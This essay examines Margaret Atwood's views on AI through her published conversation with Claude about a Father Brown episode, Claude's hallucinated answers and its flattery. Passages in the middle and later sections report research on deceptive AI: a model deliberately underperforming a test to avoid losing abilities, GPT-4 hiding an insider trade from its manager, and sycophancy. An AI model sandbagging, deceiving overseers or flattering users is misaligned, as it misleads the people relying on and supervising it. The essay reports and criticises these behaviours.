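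Scammers also impersonate authors by email. Victoria Strauss, who runs Writer Beware, has described messages that appear to come from a famous novelist, praise a little-known writer's book and, after some friendly exchanges, recommend a paid marketing service. A chatbot can add details of the victim's own plot to the praise, which makes it far more convincing than the old form letter. Atwood joked in 2023 about "ersatz fictions claiming to be by us", but the joke was about imaginary sharks, not an actual book on sale under her name.

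### A promise and a pen

Atwood ended her Granada speech by promising that "this speech was not written by Artificial Intelligence but by me". She said it lightly, but there is no reason to think she didn't mean it. The shortlisted Commonwealth writers had given the same assurance about their stories, and it did not protect Nazir. Atwood had published for six decades before ChatGPT appeared, so her readers have plenty to compare a new text with. The Commonwealth prize is free to enter and its entries are judged anonymously. Many of its finalists are near the start of their careers and can offer only their word and their drafts.

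The published speech also contains slips, such as "just has there has been", and Atwood joked in 2023 that her machine replica would at least make no typos. Errors are easy to add, though. Global Voices relays the account of a Trinidadian pupil who makes mistakes on purpose, and loses marks for them, because her school treats a perfect paper as AI work.

Atwood worked on a version of this problem long before chatbots. She came up with the LongPen in the early 2000s because she was tired of travelling to sign books. The author writes on a tablet with a stylus, the system records the movements of her hand, and a robotic arm holding an ordinary pen repeats them on a page in another city. The author and the reader can talk over a video link, so the reader can watch Atwood decide what to write and see the pen write it. Someone who later bought the same copy second-hand would have only the ink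 and the seller's word that it was Atwood who wrote it.

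## Her conversation with Claude, and how she speaks of danger

Atwood's newsletter post "Claude, you are a cutie-pie!" reproduces an evening's exchange with Anthropic's chatbot, with some small talk cut. Claude wrote most of the words in the post, which appeared three months before Atwood promised her Granada audience that no AI had written her speech. She presents the exchange as a flirtation with a "seductive and possibly psychopathic AI", and in her stage directions she bats "what's left of my eyelashes". She does not mention Anthropic's settlement with authors, which was then awaiting final approval.

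### A question about *Father Brown*

The evening began with *Father Brown*, a BBC series about a priest who solves murders in the 1950s. Atwood had already spoken of her "undying affection" for such television, according to Harvard Gazette's *Margaret Atwood dishes on new story collection* (2023). A ventriloquist called Uncle Mirth reminded her of a 2016 episode, "The Crackpot of the Empire". She remembered a party in an abandoned mill and an aristocrat falling down a lift shaft, but not who had killed him. When she couldn't find the answer online, she signed up for a free trial of Claude. A friend preferred it to other chatbots, and she approved of Anthropic for refusing to let anyone use it to "spy on everybody".

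Claude answered that Uncle Mirth was the killer. It gave his real name, named the actor who played him, and said he had sabotaged a freight lift, knowing that the selfish Sir Mortimer would push in first. Atwood replied that someone had framed Uncle Mirth. Claude apologised, reported that two fan sites had returned errors, and asked her for the answer. She said it was Henry Kirov, Uncle Mirth's nephew. Claude accepted this at once and praised the twist.

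Claude was more careful over the next few questions. It declined to guess at Henry's motive, and when Atwood said she thought his assumed name was Jacob, it noticed the "I think" and suggested checking. She then told Claude that she had found her information online and that it should have searched too. Claude searched again and described a murderer called Jacob Doyle, a nephew whose mother's family had cast her out for marrying an Irish labourer.

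This reply contradicts the correction Claude accepted earlier by making Henry one of the murderer's uncles, and neither Claude nor Atwood remarks on the change. The uncle's name is also doubtful, because the summary in PBS SoCal's *The Crackpot of the Empire* calls Uncle Mirth's brothers George and Mortimer. A chatbot generates each reply from the whole conversation so far, including its user's mistakes, so Claude may have reused Atwood's "Henry" in a new role.

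Something similar happened much later, when she invited Claude to guess who she was and reminded it that it already had her first name, having told it to call her Margaret. Claude suggested Jacob, took that back, and then doubted that she had given a name at all. Once it also had the clue that she was "roughly from Canada", it named Margaret Atwood at its first guess. This was not hard, because she had already said that she was a professional writer, read a lot of science fiction and had written an opera libretto about a Mesopotamian myth. When Claude signed off with a remark about their Tuesday evening chat, she didn't tell it that it was Thursday, "because why would I wound his male ego?"

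### Psychopaths, Claudius and the underworld

In between, Atwood asked Claude whether it had emotions, since it used words like "love". Claude answered that nobody knew for certain, and asked whether it mattered if the emotions were real so long as the responses "feel authentic". Atwood replied that it does matter among people, because psychopaths are good at imitating feelings they don't have, and nobody wants a smooth talker to lure them into a trap. She then asked whether Claude had in mind itself, her, or someone watching.

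The answer depends on whom you ask about. If Claude has no experiences, nothing can matter to it. If it has some, lawmakers and everyone else may owe it something, as its reply pointed out. Atwood's interest as a user is more practical. She needs to know what the warmth is likely to lead to, and knowing whether it is sincere doesn't settle that. A con man can be fond of the people whose money he takes, and a tired nurse can fake good cheer without harming her patients.

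Claude assured her that, unlike a psychopath, it had "no personal agenda or self-interest driving me to deceive you". Atwood remarked to her readers, "But a psychopath would say that!" The joke is sound reasoning, because harmless and harmful chatbots would both deny having an agenda, so the denial is hardly evidence either way. Better evidence would come from how a model behaves when it would gain from lying, or from studying its internal workings. Whatever interests the model has, Anthropic has a commercial one, since it sells subscriptions and Atwood was on a free trial. She comes close to this point at the end of the post, when she wonders if Claude is a "lounge lizard only out for an old lady's money".

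Claude had given Atwood the usual explanation of its name, that it honors the mathematician Claude Shannon. She suggested another source, *I, Claudius*, Robert Graves's 1934 novel about a Roman emperor who exaggerates his limp and stammer so that his murderous relatives will take him for a fool and let him live. When Claude praised the idea, she replied that she had only just thought of it, so it would be a mistake to read it as a suspicion about Anthropic.

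Researchers have tested something close to it, though. In 2024 Apollo Research, a British organisation that checks models for deception, gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet an arithmetic test, along with documents stating that a high score would lead its developers to remove some of its abilities. Claude scored much lower than it did without that threat. A model can therefore deceive as Claudius does under the right conditions, but the mistake about Uncle Mirth isn't evidence of deception. Claude had nothing to gain by getting a television plot wrong, and ignorance is enough to explain the mistake.

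Atwood then listed Claude's ancestors in myth and fiction, from the golden helpers of the Greek smith god Hephaestus through the singing doll in *The Tales of Hoffmann* to *R.U.R.*, *The Stepford Wives* and *Blade Runner*. She had been well into science fiction by high school, as she recalled in the Tanner Lectures. On her list, the Stepford wives only act as if they have feelings, but she captioned a picture of Rutger Hauer's android in *Blade Runner* to say that he "does indeed feel emotions".

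The oldest entry is the myth of Inanna, a goddess who dies in the underworld. In Atwood's telling, a god makes two beings out of fingernail dirt. They can enter the realm of the dead because they aren't really alive, and they pester its queen, Ereshkigal, until she gives up the Water of Life. Atwood wondered why the water was in the underworld. She seems to have combined two versions. The god sends the water with the two beings in the Sumerian poem, but it is already in the underworld in the later Akkadian version. Claude thanked her for the correction and offered two theories about the paradox instead of asking which version she meant.

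The Sumerian creatures don't pester Ereshkigal either. They find her groaning in pain and repeat each groan back to her in sympathy. This pleases her so much that she offers them a gift, and they ask for Inanna's body. Neither Atwood nor Claude mentioned this, but the story is the one on her list most like their conversation.

She had noticed the sympathy. When Claude told her that her unperformed libretto deserved to see the light of day, she answered that it didn't need to prop her up. Claude promised to stop cheerleading, and she replied, "Oh we all enjoy cheerleading!" Claude also conceded that its habit of encouragement was "probably baked into my training", which is likely, because developers commonly train chatbots on people's judgements of which answer is better, and people like agreement. This tendency to agree with and flatter the user is called sycophancy. In 2023 Mrinank Sharma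 and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, found that five leading assistants often gave up correct answers when a user questioned them, and that human judges sometimes preferred a well-written flattering answer to a true one. Those models are obsolete, but in 2025 Myra Cheng and colleagues found that 11 newer ones endorsed their users' actions about 50 percent more often than people did, and that users trusted the flattering answers more.

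### "Garbage in, garbage out"

In June, Atwood told the story of that evening at the Babell festival in Porto, where she was discussing her memoir, and said it was the only time she had used an AI chatbot. Deadline reported the event, and Deccan Chronicle's *Margaret Atwood Slams AI, Says It's Garbage In, Garbage Out* relays its account. Claude "gave me the wrong answer, or it lied", she said, though it didn't know it was lying, because it is a language model and not a human being. She said it had been misled by sampling a lot of television reviews, which never give away the ending. She concluded that AI is "garbage in, garbage out", and that even people who use it for business have to check its work.

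The Verge's *Margaret Atwood says the problem with AI is ‘garbage in, garbage out’*, also based on Deadline's report, omits the flirtation and describes her as "unimpressed". In March, however, she had written "I'm enjoying myself!" She may well have enjoyed the conversation and still been unimpressed by Claude's accuracy.

Atwood withdraws the word "lied" almost at once, and she is right to. Lying means saying something you believe is false in order to deceive, and nothing in the transcript suggests that Claude knew the right name and withheld it. Claude made an ordinary error when it called her Jacob, and took it back in the next line. The story of Uncle Mirth and the lift was a hallucination, a false statement that a model presents as fact. It was persuasive because so many of the details around it sounded right.

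Her reason is too broad, however, because a language model can deceive. In a 2023 experiment by Apollo Research, GPT-4 played a stock trader, made a trade on an inside tip and then hid the reason from its simulated manager.

Her account of the reviews explains part of what went wrong. PBS SoCal's summary says that Uncle Mirth appears to want revenge, and it deliberately leaves out the ending, including the killer's name. But the summary is accurate and mentions Father Brown's suspicion that one of the survivors is manipulating him, so it is hardly garbage. The answer was also available elsewhere, since Atwood told Claude she had found it by searching, and Claude then found a version of it too.

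The slogan doesn't explain why Claude guessed. A person who had read only spoiler-free reviews could have said that the reviews didn't give the ending. Poor training data also doesn't explain why Claude agreed so readily about Henry, or why it called her Jacob after she had told it her name.

Leading models differ widely in how often they guess. The firm Artificial Analysis tests models with factual questions on many subjects and measures how often they give a wrong answer when they could have admitted that they didn't know. The firm's *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) put this "hallucination rate" at 4 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 50 percent for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Three weeks later, its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported 59 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra.

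These are percentages of the questions that a model fails to answer correctly, not of all its answers. The firm's overall score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so we can work out roughly what each model did with 100 questions. Claude's row is calculated from its score of 48 and its hallucination rate.

| | Right | Wrong | Declined | Hallucination rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
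| Gemini 4 Argon | 48 | 2 | 50 | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58 | 5 | 37 | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65 | 17 | 17 | 50% |

Claude gave the most correct answers and also by far the most wrong ones. The companies don't publish their training data, but all of them draw heavily on the public web, so most of the difference probably comes from how they train a model to respond when it can't answer correctly. Atwood doesn't say which Claude model she used, and the ones tested here are later.

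Adam Kalai and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, gave an explanation in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025). Some facts follow no pattern and appear only once or twice in the training data, so a model has little chance of learning them. The killer in an old television episode may well be one of these facts. To that extent the slogan is right about the input. But developers also tune their models to do well on tests. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can raise a model's score but can't lower it.

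Kalai and colleagues propose a penalty for wrong answers. If a wrong answer loses k points and the model has a probability p of being right, a guess scores p − k(1 − p) on average, which is above zero only when p is greater than k/(1 + k). With a one-point penalty, guessing raises the expected score only when the model is more than 50 percent sure, and with a three-point penalty it has to be more than 75 percent sure. Artificial Analysis (2026) now gives avoiding hallucinations 5 percent of the weight in its main ranking of models and factual accuracy 10 percent.

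Atwood's advice to check the output is better than her slogan, but harder to follow than it sounds. Her first correction still seems to have been wrong, even though she had just watched one *Father Brown* episode, remembered bits of the other and searched online.

### Compelling and dangerous

Atwood rarely sounds frightened of AI. In October 2024, when she was 84, she told Reuters, "I'm too old to get too worried about this stuff," in the same interview where she called AI a crap poet. BusinessWorld based its headline, *Margaret Atwood, unworried by AI, continues prolific writing career*, on that remark, but she also said she would be worried if she were 30, or a graphic designer. She was talking about the risk to people's careers, and most of hers was behind her.

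In the March 2026 post she calls chatbots "compelling" and "dangerous", and says they suck you in "like a black hole". The example she has just given shows a chatbot taking up one person's evening. She then predicts job losses, which nobody intends but which will "just … happen". Some people who study AI risk take the idea of unintended harm very seriously. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose their influence over the economy and government through a long series of ordinary decisions to hand work to AI, without any system plotting against them. Atwood writes only a few lines about the harm she predicts, and mentions jobs but not human extinction or regulation.

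The phrase "just … happen" also leaves out the employers who will decide whom to replace. Atwood has been clearer about people's role when talking of the future in general. PEN America quotes her saying that the future will "depend partly on what we do in the present". The writer Cory Doctorow makes that argument about AI in an interview with Farah (2026), *AI doomerism is misplaced*, where he denies that AI's dominance is inevitable.

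In a speech in Granada in June 2026, Atwood listed the crises surrounding the one in the humanities: wars in Ukraine, Gaza and Iran, the extinction of species, dying oceans, rising prices, state debt and famine. She also listed "job disruptions", without saying what was causing them, but not AI. She had discussed AI earlier in the speech, mainly as a problem for teachers and writers. *Margaret Atwood* (Arroyo, 2026), a newspaper report on the ceremony, gave AI more prominence and included her worry about how young people use it in the summary.

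In *The AI Con* (2025), the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna recommend ridicule as a way to criticize the AI industry, because they think solemn talk of all-powerful machines, whether hopeful or fearful, helps companies sell them. The American novelist George Saunders also jokes about AI in *Model Behavior* (Saunders and Swedback, 2026), where he would welcome a cure for cancer from it but adds that "death will still arrive somehow". Atwood's best jokes are about herself. She knows that Claude is flattering her, says so in the stage directions, and keeps showing off to it anyway. Her example shows, better than an earnest warning probably could, how little it helps to know about sycophancy.

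Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, believes that AI could kill everyone. In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), he argues that people who sound embarrassed by their fears teach listeners to dismiss those fears, because listeners take their cue from the speaker. He was writing about timidity, and a joke can be bold, but some evidence suggests that humour has a similar effect. In 2015 Peter McGraw and colleagues found that funny public-service messages could leave people less inclined to act on a problem than serious ones, apparently because a joke implies that the problem isn't so bad.

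Atwood's irony therefore works better for some dangers than for others. A reader who recognises the pleasure of being flattered can close the chatbot, or at least check what it says, but she offers only "Buckle up" to a reader whose job is at risk.
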